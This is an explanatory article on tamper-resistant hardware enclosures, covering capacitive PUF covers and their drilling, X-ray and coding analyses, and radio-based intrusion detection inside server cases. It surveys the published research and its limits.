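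These 665 bits are calculated for ideal conditions. In practice the intervals must also allow for temperature drift, so Immler and colleagues widened them to about 6.6 femtofarads, which gives 40 intervals across the measuring range and 4.18 bits per node. The min-entropy per node is lower, at 3.46 bits, because the most likely interval contains about one value in eleven. This gives about 443 bits of min-entropy for the whole cover.

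Before quantization, the device subtracts from each value the average of the 16 differential nodes that share a transmitting pair. This removes a bias in the layout and most of the temperature drift, but it also reduces the totals above. The 16 corrected values must add up to zero, so the last one follows from the other 15. With eight pairs, roughly eight of the 128 values add no information.

The other effect is that neighboring nodes resemble each other slightly. Immler and colleagues estimated how uncertain a destroyed node remains to someone who knows the nodes around it. They used a method derived from data compression and 32 intervals, for which the formula gives about 3.9 bits. Knowing the nearest ring of neighbors left 3.7 bits, and knowing the nodes up to three rings away left 3.1. A compression method can only find patterns that appear in the available data, so the true uncertainty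 may be lower still. The researchers attribute the resemblance to the crude layout and the circuit-board process.

Even 443 bits may not be enough for a 128-bit key, because helper data, error correction and the possibility that an attacker reads part of the fingerprint all reduce the total. Maringer and Hiller later calculated that a practical design needs at least 459 cells of three bits each.

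### Two checks before the device starts

The evaluation unit that measures the cover is inside it, on the protected board. It is built around an ordinary microcontroller, which draws about 0.6 watts. At power-up the unit runs two checks in sequence.

The first check detects broken and shorted tracks. Both ends of every electrode lead to the connector. The unit puts a voltage on one end of a transmitting electrode and monitors the far ends of all the transmitting electrodes. If the signal does not reach the far end of the same electrode, the track is broken, and if it appears at the far end of another, the two are touching. The unit tests the receiving electrodes with a small current instead, because their amplifiers are too sensitive for a direct voltage. The check is also useful at the factory, where it distinguishes defective covers from those with merely unusual values.

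For the second check, the unit reconstructs the key from the 128 differences. If the key is right, the unit uses it to decrypt the firmware or the secrets of the system inside. The microcontroller never passes the key on and only accepts requests to encrypt or decrypt data, so malicious software elsewhere on the board can't copy the key. Immler and colleagues also combine the cover's key with a secret in the microcontroller, so an attacker needs both.

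The broken-track check, like the sensors in older chip coatings, gives only a yes-or-no result, which an attacker might forge. The second check doesn't have this weakness.

### Monitoring while the device runs

Once the device is running, the cover serves as an alarm. The unit repeats the broken-track check and the capacitance measurements in turn, and erases the secrets if any of these conditions fails:

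- Every electrode is intact.
- Each differential node is within a fixed distance of the value that it had at power-up.
- Each differential node has changed by no more than a set amount since the previous measurement.
- Each of the 256 absolute capacitances is within about 15% of the average of them all.

The limit relative to power-up detects slow manipulation, and the limit on the rate of change detects sudden manipulation. The absolute measurement is meant to detect damage that affects both nodes of a pair equally and so partly cancels in the difference. Temperature moves all absolute values up or down together, so it has little effect on a comparison with their common average.

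An attacker might cut the alarm line in one quick stroke. To guard against this, the unit continuously sends the protected system two independent signals, one with a randomly varying pulse rate. If the signals stop or become irregular, the system erases its own secrets. Measuring all 128 differences once, without averaging, takes about 38 milliseconds. The check for broken tracks is much faster.

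### Drilling through the cover

Immler and colleagues drilled holes into several covers and compared the readings before and after, averaging 200 measurements to remove noise. For every hole that cut an electrode, they first had to turn off the broken-track check, which would otherwise have stopped the device immediately. The results therefore show how much protection remains when this check, the simplest defense, has failed.

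A 0.3-millimeter hole always cuts at least one transmitting and one receiving electrode. The transmitting electrode belongs to a pair that forms a differential node with each of the 16 receiving electrodes, so 16 values change. The receiving electrode forms a node with each of the eight transmitting pairs, and one of these nodes is already counted, so seven more values change. The hole therefore shifts at least 23 of the 128 differential nodes by a full interval or more. Each node holds 3.46 bits of min-entropy, so the hole destroys about 80 bits.

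The actual damage was usually greater. A cut leaves part of an electrode without a connection, and this loose piece disturbs the readings of other nodes:

| Damage | Differential nodes with a wrong value | Min-entropy destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole near the start of an electrode | all but one | nearly all |
| 0.3 mm hole near the middle | 47 (at least 23 expected) | at least 80 bits |
| 5 mm hole, electrodes repaired | 18 | 62 bits |
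| 0.3 mm hole, electrodes repaired | 8 | about 28 bits |

Immler and colleagues also tested two holes in one cover, and single holes that cut a pair of neighboring electrodes at the same point. Two holes changed almost every node. Cutting a pair of transmitting electrodes reduced the change in their differences from more than 10,000 measuring units to just under 4,000, which is still about eight intervals. The absolute measurement showed the damage clearly.

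*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) confirms that a hole causes errors mainly in the groups of nodes that share the damaged transmitting electrodes. The hole also widens the distribution of values across the whole sensor.

Here the mesh has a clear advantage over a particle coating, in which a hole mainly affects nearby sensors. Every electrode in the mesh runs across the whole cover, so a hole at any point alters a complete row and column of nodes. With 32 electrodes in each direction, an unrepaired hole would destroy at least 16 + 32 − 1 = 47 nodes.

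Repairing the cut electrodes takes away most of this advantage, because the long-range damage disappears and only the changes near the hole and along the receiving electrodes remain. Eight wrong nodes are still enough for detection. Temperature typically produces fewer than three to five, and the error-correcting code only needs to handle about that many, so the key would still come out wrong. The absolute capacitances also changed noticeably after both repairs.

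An attacker who could read all the undamaged values through the hole would only have to guess the remaining eight. These hold about 28 bits of min-entropy, or some 200 million combinations, and 33 bits of Shannon entropy. An ordinary computer can search either number. For the 5-millimeter hole the loss was 62 bits, which Immler and colleagues also no longer consider beyond the reach of computation. They point instead to the practical difficulty of the attack, and acknowledge that commercial circuit-board material limits how hard they can make repairs. They suggest mixing random particles into the plastic or using other materials for the tracks.

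The experiments favored the attacker in some respects. In the test with the 5-millimeter hole, the researchers had already opened the chip they wanted to examine, left out the heat sink that would be in the way, and done part of the repair before mounting the cover. They also knew the layout and the measured values. The researchers know of no way to read the fingerprint through a single repaired 0.3-millimeter hole.

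There were few trials. Each result comes from one cover, and some attacks took several attempts. The 2019 paper also leaves the choice of error-correcting code to later work, so the key's failure is inferred from the number of wrong nodes, not observed in a complete key generator.

### X-ray inspection

X-raying the cover leaves no trace, so if the images revealed the capacitances, an attacker could calculate the key without drilling. Immler and colleagues used a Shimadzu X-ray machine, which manufacturers use to find faults in circuit boards, to examine a cover with a 0.2-millimeter hole. The two-dimensional and three-dimensional images, taken through the solid copper shield, clearly showed the mesh and the hole but did not reveal the nodes' capacitances.

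This is likely because a two-dimensional image from above does not show the rough edges of the tracks, and even the three-dimensional images did not resolve the surfaces between them. Someone would also have to estimate the capacitance of about 1,800 crossings per node and add them up, so small errors would accumulate. To put a differential node in the right interval, the sums for two nodes of 50,000 femtofarads each must be accurate to about 6.6 femtofarads, or one part in 7,500.

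The result applies to one machine, and Immler and colleagues limit their claim to the imaging technology they had. The images also showed where the tracks run, which would help an attacker plan where to drill. IBM's envelope makes its tracks hard to see in X-rays and varies the layout from one device to the next, whereas all the Fraunhofer covers have the same layout. The researchers had an idea for varying it electronically by combining different pieces of the mesh in each measurement, but the commercial parts in their circuit did not allow it.

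### Attacker model and untested attacks

The researchers claim protection only against holes of 0.3 millimeters or more. They considered the test rules, needle sizes and how deep a thin drill can go. A fine drill bit can cut to about 15 times its diameter, or 4.5 millimeters for a 0.3-millimeter bit. The top cover's surface is 7.4 millimeters above the board, so they assume that a practical attack needs a diameter of at least 0.5 millimeters. They rule out laser drilling because it makes cone-shaped holes. Even under favorable assumptions, such a hole would be about 0.24 millimeters wide at the surface and still not reach the chip.

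Protection against smaller holes is uncertain. Immler and colleagues write that a 0.2-millimeter drill is guaranteed to break at least one electrode. But their rule of three track widths does not guarantee this, because a hole of that size can remove half the width of two neighboring tracks without cutting through either. With a 0.1-millimeter drill, they expect only a chance of a break.

The aim was physical security comparable to FIPS 140-2 level 3, one level below IBM's modules. No test laboratory has certified the cover, and the study was not an attempt at certification. Evaluators score the effort that a complete attack takes, including the equipment, the expertise and the number of devices destroyed, so a hole alone does not count as a successful attack. A product passes if the score is high enough. An enclosure could therefore pass even if its key could in theory be found by search.

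Several attacks remained untested:

- **Removing the cover.** Immler and colleagues regard this as impractical, because adhesives and screws hold the parts together and bending the sheet back would crack the copper. They did not try it on a finished unit. The test units had no potting resin, and the researchers excluded the seam between cover and board from the study.
- **Patching a hole with a piece from another cover.** They did not have a laser that could cut the material. They expect a patch to change the fingerprint noticeably, because covers from different batches and manufacturers differed.
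- **Touching the electrodes with probes.** A good probe adds more than 20 femtofarads, about three intervals, and an attacker would need access to all the electrodes and would have to open the shield in many places. The group was still developing equipment to test this.
- **Dissolving the layers with chemicals.** The researchers say that this lies outside their expertise.

They evaluated only the top cover and expected the bottom one to behave the same way. They tested temperature and artificial aging on covers that were not fully assembled. At the 2019 conference, Immler and colleagues called the result "only a tiny step" toward secure enclosures without a battery, and said that the use of commercial parts had reached its limits, especially for repairs.

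### FORTRESS and later versions

The next prototype, described in *FORTRESS* (Garb, Obermaier and colleagues, 2021), returned to the envelope and combined it with a dedicated measuring chip in a complete design for a hardware security module. The 2019 cover had used a microcontroller and separate amplifiers to take measurements, and its designers had hoped that a single chip would measure faster and with less noise and would be harder to tamper with.

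FORTRESS also covered the time before and after the first power-up, whereas earlier papers had concentrated on deriving a key and detecting intrusions. Garb and colleagues added a procedure for shipping the module, when no circuit is monitoring the envelope, and a key-generation scheme that allows the device to be enrolled again later. They also developed a new version of the software that manages keys inside the module.

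The most recent prototype, described in *PUF-Based Tamper Protection for Global Satellite Navigation* (Huber, Sedlmaier and colleagues, 2025), protects satellite navigation electronics in unguarded places. A more flexible foil wraps around the electronics, and the measuring circuit takes up less space. The circuit again uses separate components instead of the dedicated chip in FORTRESS.

There is still no sign of a finished product. Fraunhofer EMFT's *Tamper Protection for Electronic Systems* describes foils made by lithography on continuous rolls, which could make them cheap enough for a broader market. The institute has made demonstrators, holds patents and offers to adapt the technology for industrial customers, but names no device on sale that uses it.

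## Correcting noise without correcting damage

The Fraunhofer researchers left the choice of error-correcting code for their cover to later work. The choice affects security because a code can repair drilling damage as if it were noise, and an intruder can use the public helper data to work out the values that a hole destroyed.

The code helps an intruder more than it helps the device. The device has to locate wrong readings before it can correct them, while the intruder knows where the hole is and, because all the covers have the same layout, which nodes it destroyed. An ordinary code that can correct four wrong values in unknown places can also fill in eight missing values in known places. A 0.3-millimeter hole with repaired electrodes destroyed eight nodes of the tested cover, and temperature alone can change three to five. A code that corrects the changes caused by temperature could therefore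 let the intruder skip the 28-bit search, provided that the other 120 readings are right.

### Codes that correct only small shifts

Noise usually moves a value by one interval, while drilling can move it much farther. Reed-Solomon codes, a common type of error-correcting code, correct a value whether it has moved by one interval or by thirty. *New Insights to Key Derivation for Tamper-Evident Physical Unclonable Functions* (Immler and Uppund, 2019) proposes codes that correct only shifts to nearby intervals.

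Tamper sensitivity is how far an attacker can shift a value before the device is certain to detect the change, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Equal-probability intervals do badly by this measure because the outermost ones are wide. An earlier scheme with a variable-length code was less sensitive to tampering than plain equal-width intervals with no code. The new codes yielded over 21% more secret bits than earlier schemes with equal-width intervals.

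Such codes make it harder for a damaged device to start, but they don't stop an intruder who does the calculation elsewhere. The four-sensor toy device used such a code, and its public remainder still revealed sensor B's value.

### The wiretap channel

In 1975 Wyner studied a sender whose message reaches both its intended receiver and an eavesdropper, who gets a worse copy. He showed that the sender can keep the message secret without sharing a key with the receiver beforehand. The sender mixes in enough random filler to take up all the information the eavesdropper can get, but little enough that the receiver can recover both the filler and the message.

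In a PUF enclosure, the sender is the device at enrollment and the message is the key. The receiver is the same device at a later power-up, with some noise in its readings. The eavesdropper is the intruder, who sees a partly destroyed fingerprint.

Suppose a cover has five nodes that each give one bit without noise, and any hole destroys one of them. The key is 1 if the number of ones among the five bits is odd and 0 if it is even. The intact device reads all five bits and computes the key. An intruder who makes a hole can read only four, which leaves the key equally likely to be 0 or 1.

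Wyner's formula for the secrecy capacity, the largest number of secret bits per value that a code can deliver, is

C = max [ I(A;B) − I(A;E) ]

Here A is what the sender transmits, B is what the receiver gets and E is what the eavesdropper gets. I(A;B) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that B reveals about A. The maximum is over the ways the sender can choose A. Manufacturing fixes a fingerprint's values, so the designer can choose only the quantization intervals. In the example, the device gets 1 bit per node and the intruder gets 0.8 on average, so the capacity is 0.2 bits per node, or one key bit for every five nodes.

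With eight equally likely intervals, each node of the Fraunhofer cover holds 3 bits, of which the device recovers about 2.98 despite noise. A hole that destroys 23 of the 128 nodes leaves the intruder 82% of that, or about 2.44 bits per node. The capacity is the difference, about 0.54 bits per node, or 69 bits for the whole cover. This matches 3 bits for each of the 23 destroyed nodes, because a code can keep secret only the information that the hole destroys.

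### A polar code for the cover

Garb and three colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built a code on this principle in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*. They considered one intruder who removes the envelope from a switched-off device and tries to decrypt its data, and another who drills into a running device and tries not to trigger the erasure of its secrets. Their code is meant for holes of 250 to 300 micrometers. They left smaller holes to other measures, such as a thicker casing.

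Many PUFs discard their least reliable values, but on a cover this would create blind spots where a drill could pass without changing the key. Garb and colleagues therefore used all 128 nodes. Their code treats each node as a single symbol with 8, 16 or 32 possible values, rather than converting its interval number to bits. In the Gray code for eight intervals, intervals 0 and 7 are 000 and 100, so a drill that moved a node's value from one end of the range to the other would cause only a one-bit error.

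The code is a polar code, which combines symbols so that some become easier to recover and others harder. The basic step turns two symbols, u₁ and u₂, into

c₁ = u₁ + αu₂ and c₂ = u₂

where α is a constant. To recover u₁, the decoder needs both c₁ and c₂ to be right, so u₁ is now less reliable. Once it knows u₁, it can obtain u₂ from either c₁ or c₂, so u₂ is more reliable. After seven layers of such steps on 128 symbols, some positions are almost always right and others are close to random.

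Garb and colleagues simulated 100,000 fingerprints based on measurements of the 115 covers, with noise and temperature changes, and again with drilling damage. From the results they sorted the positions into three groups. For eight intervals, and an error rate of at most one in a million per position, the groups were:

- 26 positions that are too unreliable even for the device, which the code fixes at zero.
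- 22 positions that the intruder can also read, which the code fills with random symbols.
- 80 positions that the device can read reliably and the intruder can't, which hold the secret.

The reported secret length of 306 bits includes the 22 filler positions. At 20 °C, the device failed to recover the secret about once in a million attempts with a decoder that keeps eight candidates at a time, and four times in a million with a simpler one. The design allows for temperatures from 5 to 35 °C.

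They calculated security from the decoder's error rates on damaged fingerprints. The stricter the reliability requirement, the lower it was:

| Allowed error rate per position | Reliable positions | Claimed security (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 121 | 158 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 112 | 131 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 102 | 100 |

Finer intervals gave worse results. At the strictest setting, the claimed security was 35 bits with 16 intervals and 59 bits with 32. The 100 bits for eight intervals is more than the 69 bits that the hole destroys.

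### Digital and analog attackers

Maringer and Hiller asked how much security any code could provide, given the number of cells, their term for measured values. Each differential node of the cover is one cell. Their "digital attacker" drills one hole and taps the wire that carries the digitized values from the measuring circuit to the key calculation. This attacker gets a single reading, with ordinary noise, because the device then detects the damage and locks itself. The hole destroys 18% of the cells.

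Their "analog attacker" also taps the analog wires and measures them as often and as precisely as desired, which removes the noise. This takes more holes, which Maringer and Hiller assume destroy 36% of the cells. They don't derive this figure, and say only that it is reasonable to expect a significant extra loss.

### Helper data that reveals nothing

In both cases, the attacker also has the helper data. With equal-probability intervals, the usual offset to the middle of the interval can reveal a lot about the value. If a cover's values have a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads and the designer uses eight such intervals, the middle four are only about 10 femtofarads wide. An offset of 6 femtofarads is more than half their width, so the value must lie in one of the four outer intervals, and the attacker learns at least one bit. Garb and colleagues accepted some leakage as unavoidable and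 argued that the offsets are hard to reach inside the enclosure, but that argument is weak against someone who has already removed the envelope.

Maringer and Hiller use helper data that is statistically independent of the secret. The device stores how far through its interval a value lies, as a fraction of the interval's probability:

w = (F(x) − F(q)) / p

F(x) is the share of values below x, q is the interval's lower bound, and p is the probability that a value falls in the interval. The result is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in every interval.

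In an example with four equally likely intervals, a node is enrolled at 5.7 femtofarads. About 57.5% of all values are lower, so the node is in the third interval, which runs from 50% to 75%, and its fractional position within that interval, w, is 7.5 / 25 = 0.3. The points 30% of the way through the four intervals are −43.2, −13.6, 5.7 and 28.0 femtofarads. If the device later measures 7.1 femtofarads, it selects the nearest of these points and recovers the third interval. An attacker who knows only that w is 0.3 has four equally likely candidates for the interval.

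This method resembles the rank conversion on the Philips chip but works for intervals of any width. When the intervals are not equally likely, the device moves the border between two candidates toward the less likely one. The designer must know the distribution of the values accurately, which Immler and Uppund regard as a practical drawback of such schemes.

### How many cells a key needs

Dividing 128 bits by the capacity of 0.54 gives about 239 cells, but a code reaches its capacity only with an unlimited number of cells. For a limited number n, Maringer and Hiller show that a code exists with a rate R, in key bits per cell, of roughly at least

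R = C − √(V₁/n) × Q⁻¹(ε) − √(V₂/n) × Q⁻¹(δ)

Here ε is the probability that the device fails to recover its key, and δ limits how much the attacker can learn. V₁ and V₂ measure how much the information per cell varies for the device and the attacker, respectively. Q⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, about 4.8 for an ε of 10⁻⁶ and 13.1 for a δ of 2⁻¹²⁸.

With four equally likely intervals, the device almost never misreads a cell and V₁ is close to zero. The capacity is 0.36 bits per cell, so 1,399 cells provide about 504 bits. The last term subtracts about 376 of them, leaving the 128 bits of the key.

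A second formula gives the number of cells below which no code can succeed. The table shows both numbers for 128-bit security against the digital attacker, with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ and equally likely intervals.

| Intervals (bits per cell) | Minimum at 18% loss | Sufficient at 18% loss | Minimum at 10% loss | Sufficient at 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1) | 1,038 | 1,938 | 1,902 | 3,645 |
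| 4 (2) | 606 | 1,399 | 1,117 | 2,664 |
| 8 (3) | 459 | 1,508 | 850 | 3,178 |
| 16 (4) | 420 | 2,194 | 779 | 5,502 |
| 32 (5) | 401 | 2,150 | 744 | 5,390 |

The true requirement lies between the two numbers. Finer intervals lower the minimum, but the smallest number sure to be enough occurs at two bits per cell. A much stricter failure rate of 10⁻⁹ raises it only from 1,399 to 1,400.

For the analog attacker, 1,399 cells of two bits are also enough, even though that attacker destroys twice as many. Half of the cells destroyed by the first hole and the extra holes are still known from the digital reading, so 18% remain unknown in either case. The analog attacker's only advantage is freedom from noise, which hardly matters with four intervals but matters a great deal with finer ones. It raises the sufficient number of cells from 2,194 to 5,983 at 16 intervals, and to above 20,000 at 32. With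 32 intervals, the device recovers only about 3.8 of the 5 bits in a cell, while the attacker averages about 3.9. Equal-width intervals are less affected, and with 16 of them 1,355 cells are enough.

The minimum of 459 depends on the simplifying assumption that each cell is destroyed at random with a probability of 18%. The total therefore varies, and the code needs a reserve for unlucky cases. In the attack Maringer and Hiller consider, a hole destroys a fixed number of cells. They acknowledge this difference but still consider their results rather accurate because the average is the same. With a fixed number, the minimum could be lower than 459, but not below about 239, because the hole must destroy at least 128 bits.

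### Why the polar code can't provide 100 bits

By the same bound, a design with eight intervals and a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ needs at least 389 cells for 100-bit security, but the polar-code design has 128. The bound holds for every code whose offsets leak nothing, so either the design's offsets leak information about the secret, or they don't and its security is below 100 bits for another reason.

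Maringer and Hiller also give a simpler argument that doesn't depend on random losses. The hole destroys 23 nodes of 3 bits each, so an intruder who reads the other 105 correctly has at most 2⁶⁹ combinations to try.

They add that the positions fixed at zero reduce this further, but they don't calculate by how much. The reduction could be large. Each fixed position gives the intruder a public equation linking the values of the nodes, so there are 26 equations for 23 unknown values. If 23 of these equations are independent, they determine all the missing values.

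The two groups modeled the damage differently, which probably explains much of the gap. Garb and colleagues treated it as a higher symbol error rate, as if the intruder didn't know which symbols were wrong. Maringer and Hiller treated the destroyed cells as missing symbols in known positions, which is more realistic when every cover has the same layout.

### The tested cover against these counts

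Maringer and Hiller took their noise figures from the measurements on the 115 pieces, so the figures match the cover. They used the noise of a single reading, 1.7 femtofarads. Averaging ten readings would lower it, but this would change little for cells of two or three bits, where noise already has almost no effect.

The 18% damage figure comes from the 2018 envelope, which has 128 differential nodes, like the cover, and loses 23 of them to a 0.3-millimeter hole. It only partly matches the cover's results. The cover lost at least 23 nodes in the tests without repairs, but only 8, or about 6%, after the researchers repaired the cut electrodes. At three bits per node, those 8 nodes hold 24 bits, which gives about 17 million combinations.

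For unrepaired holes, the cover has just over a quarter of the 459-cell minimum and about an eleventh of the 1,400 cells that would be enough. The shortfall is greater for repaired holes, as the columns for 10% loss show.

Adding cells doesn't solve the problem if the hole destroys a smaller share of them. In every case with 8 intervals, a hole must destroy at least 83 to 85 cells, and the sufficient designs with 4 intervals lose about 250 to 270. A mesh with 40 transmitting pairs and 35 receiving electrodes has 1,400 nodes, but a hole that cuts one electrode in each layer destroys only 40 + 35 − 1 = 74 of them, or 5%. To keep the loss near 18%, the tracks must also be narrower, so that the same hole cuts several electrodes. Maringer and Hiller mention shrinking the mesh's features as a way to reach the required number of cells.

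### Temperature, neighbors and missing codes

The calculations include only random measurement noise, not humidity or aging. Maringer and Hiller assume that the device can compensate for predictable effects such as temperature. Garb and colleagues found that some drift remains on the cover after the usual correction, which subtracts the average of each group of nodes. Between 20 and 60 °C, most nodes moved by up to 9 femtofarads, and the largest shift was 20 femtofarads, about twelve times the standard deviation of the noise. In the example with four intervals, a shift of 10 femtofarads can be enough to choose the wrong candidate.

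The theory also assumes that cells are independent. On the real cover, neighboring nodes resemble each other and a few values are redundant, so the cover needs more cells.

Finally, the figure of 1,400 cells relies on a proof that a suitable code exists, but Maringer and Hiller did not construct a practical one. They also assume that the error-correcting code's helper data leaks nothing, and they don't consider what an attacker could learn from the cables that pass through the foil.

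## Radio measurement of a closed case

A capacitive cover or envelope has to surround everything it protects and cannot be resealed after it is opened for a repair. A radio transmitter and receiver inside an ordinary metal case can monitor much of the interior with only two antennas. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anti-Tamper Radio* on an empty box and a running server, with a robot that pushed needles through the lid. Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2022) lists it as a paper for the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

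The device compares each radio measurement with a stored reference and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. Because it does not derive a key from the measurement, it needs a battery, as IBM's modules do, and has to treat any loss of power as an intrusion, since someone could have altered the monitoring circuit while the power was off.

### How a needle changes the echoes

The transmitter sends out a wave that reflects off the walls, circuit boards, heat sinks and cables. Copies of the wave reach the receiver along many paths of different lengths, and the receiver measures their sum. Two copies whose paths differ by 5 centimeters weaken each other at 3 GHz, because the wavelength is 10 centimeters and one arrives half a cycle late. At 6 GHz the wavelength is 5 centimeters, so the delay is a full cycle and the copies add up.

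The received strength therefore rises and falls with frequency in a pattern that depends on everything in the case. This pattern is the channel response:

H(f) = Σ aᵢ × e^(−j2πfτᵢ)

Each path i contributes a wave of strength aᵢ that arrives after a travel time τᵢ, and f is the frequency. A metal needle adds paths to this sum because the wave drives a current along it, and this current radiates a weak wave. In a case with reflective walls, the waves cross the interior many times before they fade, so even a thin needle disturbs many paths.

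Staat and colleagues argue that nobody can practically calculate the response from the contents of the case, or the contents from the response. An intruder therefore can't work out which other object to insert to cancel the needle's effect.

The researchers' main instrument was a vector network analyzer, a laboratory device that sends one frequency at a time and measures what arrives. It stepped through 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz, with wavelengths of roughly 3 to 14 centimeters. They kept only the signal strength at each frequency and discarded the phase, which is prone to measurement errors. They averaged ten passes of about 250 milliseconds each, so each reading took about two and a half seconds.

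### From a response to an alarm

To compare a new response with the reference, the device calculates a distance for each frequency. If a is the reference strength and b the new one, the formula in the paper simplifies to

d = (a − b)² / (a² + b²)

The distance is 0 if the strengths are equal and approaches 1 if they are very different. The average over all frequencies is the mean normalized deviation, and the device raises an alarm when this exceeds a threshold. An example with four frequencies and made-up strengths:

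| Frequency | Reference | With needle | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GHz | 100 | 98 | 0.0002 |
| 4 GHz | 20 | 22 | 0.0045 |
| 6 GHz | 5 | 8 | 0.1011 |
| 8 GHz | 60 | 58 | 0.0006 |

The mean is 0.027, and nearly all of it comes from 6 GHz, where the needle raised a weak signal by 60%. Staat and colleagues divide by the signal strength because it can vary by several orders of magnitude across the frequencies of a real response. A plain difference would mostly reflect the strong frequencies and miss large relative changes in the weak ones.

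Weak signals are also the most easily disturbed by noise and harmless changes in the case. During enrollment, the researchers record 300 responses while the computer runs under varying load, and note the largest distance at each frequency. They then drop the 30% of frequencies that fluctuate most. This requires no trial intrusions, so a manufacturer could do it for every unit.

### Needles in an empty box

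The robot could position a needle to within a hundredth of a millimeter. Ruhr-Universität Bochum quotes Staat and Tobisch as saying that fraudsters have used needles to tap card data from payment terminals. The needle also let the researchers vary the size of an intrusion and repeat it exactly.

The empty aluminum box measured 60 by 31 by 11 centimeters and had 416 holes in its lid. The robot lowered a 0.3-millimeter needle through 84 of them in 4-millimeter steps. The response changed noticeably only once the needle was about 10 millimeters inside, and from there the change grew roughly in proportion to the depth. Thicker needles also caused larger changes.

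In tests with needles of different sizes, the system detected one only 0.1 millimeters thick at a depth of 16 millimeters. Staat and colleagues ran these tests at 21 holes along the line between the two antennas, where the method is most sensitive, in an unheated box with no fans or other contents.

They then made the box less reflective by adding a circuit board or a mat that absorbs radio waves. In each case the robot inserted a 0.3-millimeter needle 45 millimeters deep at every hole. Both objects reduced the needle's effect, but the needle was still detectable at every position, even with the absorber. Echoes in a real server that was switched off faded about as quickly as those in the box with the absorber.

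Needles near the side walls had less effect than needles in the middle. Staat and colleagues cite a rule from earlier research that the zone within a quarter of a wavelength of a metal wall may be insensitive. A quarter of a wavelength is about 8 millimeters at 9 GHz and almost 4 centimeters at 2 GHz.

### Ten days in a running server

The server was a Dell PowerEdge 2850, a rack unit of 45 by 76 by 9 centimeters. Its fans move metal blades through the field, and its parts expand as they warm. When the researchers plugged the server in, started it and put it under load, the response jumped with each change of state rather than drifting steadily away from the reference. It moved back toward the reference when the load ended.

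The lid had 636 holes, but the parts underneath let a needle go in far enough at only 170. Even with the fans off, the needle had little effect at many of these because components blocked the path between the holes and the antennas. Staat and colleagues limited the remaining tests to 117 holes in the well-covered region, 69% of the accessible ones. They write that protecting the rest would require more antennas.

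The underside of the server's main board is another weak spot, because the board lies close to the metal floor and its underside is probably in the insensitive zone near the wall. Staat and colleagues think only a redesign of the server could fix this.

In the main trial, the robot repeatedly inserted a needle 1 millimeter thick to a depth of 40 millimeters over ten days. The processors alternated between idle and full load about every three hours, and their temperature changed by more than 20 °C. Some insertions were hard to distinguish from the effect of the load when stable frequencies were not selected. Selecting stable frequencies left only a slight overlap between the two, at a few times.

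The researchers set the threshold so that no normal reading in the trial would have caused an alarm. The network analyzer then detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 holes, varying over time. They repeated the measurements with ultra-wideband radio chips, which send very short pulses and cost less than five dollars each, and detected the needle at 90 to 108 holes.

These results are probably better than a product would achieve, because the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the normal readings from the whole trial, and a product needs its threshold before it goes into service. A false alarm may also erase secrets permanently, so ten days without one is weak evidence for a device that has to run for years. Staat and colleagues note that shipping would add larger temperature swings, humidity, vibration and shocks. They suggest gradually updating the reference to follow slow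 drift, but say this might enable a new attack.

### Intrusions that the robot did not try

All the needles were solid metal, and the holes were in the lid before the reference measurement. The tests therefore did not cover drilling, which might itself trigger the alarm in a real attack. They also did not cover needles designed to disturb the radio signal less. Staat and colleagues suggest a plastic needle that barely affects radio waves and carries a wire less than 0.05 millimeters thick, or a needle with only a small metal tip.

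In the experiments, the robot also waited for each measurement to finish before moving the needle. The laboratory system needs about two and a half seconds for an averaged reading. The cheap chips take 700 milliseconds for a single pass, so ten passes would take seven seconds. An intruder who found the right wire and copied a secret from it within that time might finish before the alarm. The researchers did not optimize for speed and expect further engineering to shorten the measurement.

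### A surface with switchable reflections

The 2021 design uses 7 GHz of bandwidth, and radio regulations restrict transmissions over such a wide range. An attacker can also deceive the receiver by sending a signal into the case that imitates a normal response. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) addresses both problems, as well as fan noise, with a panel of many small reflecting elements. Electronics switch each element between states that delay the reflected wave by different amounts, so the device can change the pattern of echoes without moving anything.

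The panel makes up for lost bandwidth because every setting gives a new response at the same frequency. A needle at a point where the waves cancel has almost no effect on the response. Measuring over a wide range of frequencies solves this because different wavelengths cancel at different points. Changing the reflections with the panel also moves those points. The panel let the researchers reduce the bandwidth from several gigahertz to as little as 20 MHz.

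The settings also differ in how strongly they reveal a small change. If a needle adds 0.02 to a received strength of 1, the distance is only 0.0002. In a setting where the other waves nearly cancel and the received strength is 0.1, the same 0.02 gives a distance of 0.016, about 80 times as much. This gain holds only while the needle's contribution stays above the receiver's noise.

The panel makes a normal response harder to imitate because the correct response depends on the current setting. If the device changes settings unpredictably, a recording of one response is soon of little use. Resistance to fan noise also depends on comparing many settings, since a fan does not disturb them all equally.

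The panel and its control wiring take up space in the device. The panel's elements work well only in a limited frequency band, so it can't simply be added to a system that uses the whole range from 2 to 9 GHz. Each setting also needs its own reference measurement and makes a complete check take longer.

### Deriving a key from the case

Christian Zenger, David Holin and Lars Steinschulte, from the same group, had earlier presented a more ambitious idea, *Enclosure-PUF*, at the 35th Chaos Communication Congress, a large hacker conference in Germany. They proposed deriving a key from the way radio waves spread in a case, with no alarm circuit. They demonstrated the idea with a cheap testbed made with aluminum foil, and with needles that went through the case. Staat and colleagues point out that the talk included no results from repeatable tampering experiments.

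A monitoring device only needs a response that stays the same until someone interferes. If the response is used to derive a key, it must also be hard for an attacker to guess. Staat and colleagues write that their system could be seen as a PUF, but that finding and analyzing a source of entropy for a key is not trivial.

Servers of the same model have the same case, boards and heat sinks, so their design determines much of the radio response. An attacker could learn that part by buying and measuring another server of the same model. Only small differences, such as the exact position of each cable, are unique to one unit.

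Neighboring frequencies also give similar values. If the echoes fade within 10 nanoseconds, the response changes noticeably only over steps of about 100 MHz, so the 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz would give only about 70 independent values. Longer echoes would give more independent values, but a case full of boards and cables shortens the echoes.

Noise is another obstacle. A needle in a case changes most of the values slightly, while a hole in a mesh changes a few by a large amount. In the server, fans and temperature sometimes changed the values as much as the needle did, so quantization intervals wide enough to absorb those changes could also absorb the needle's effect.

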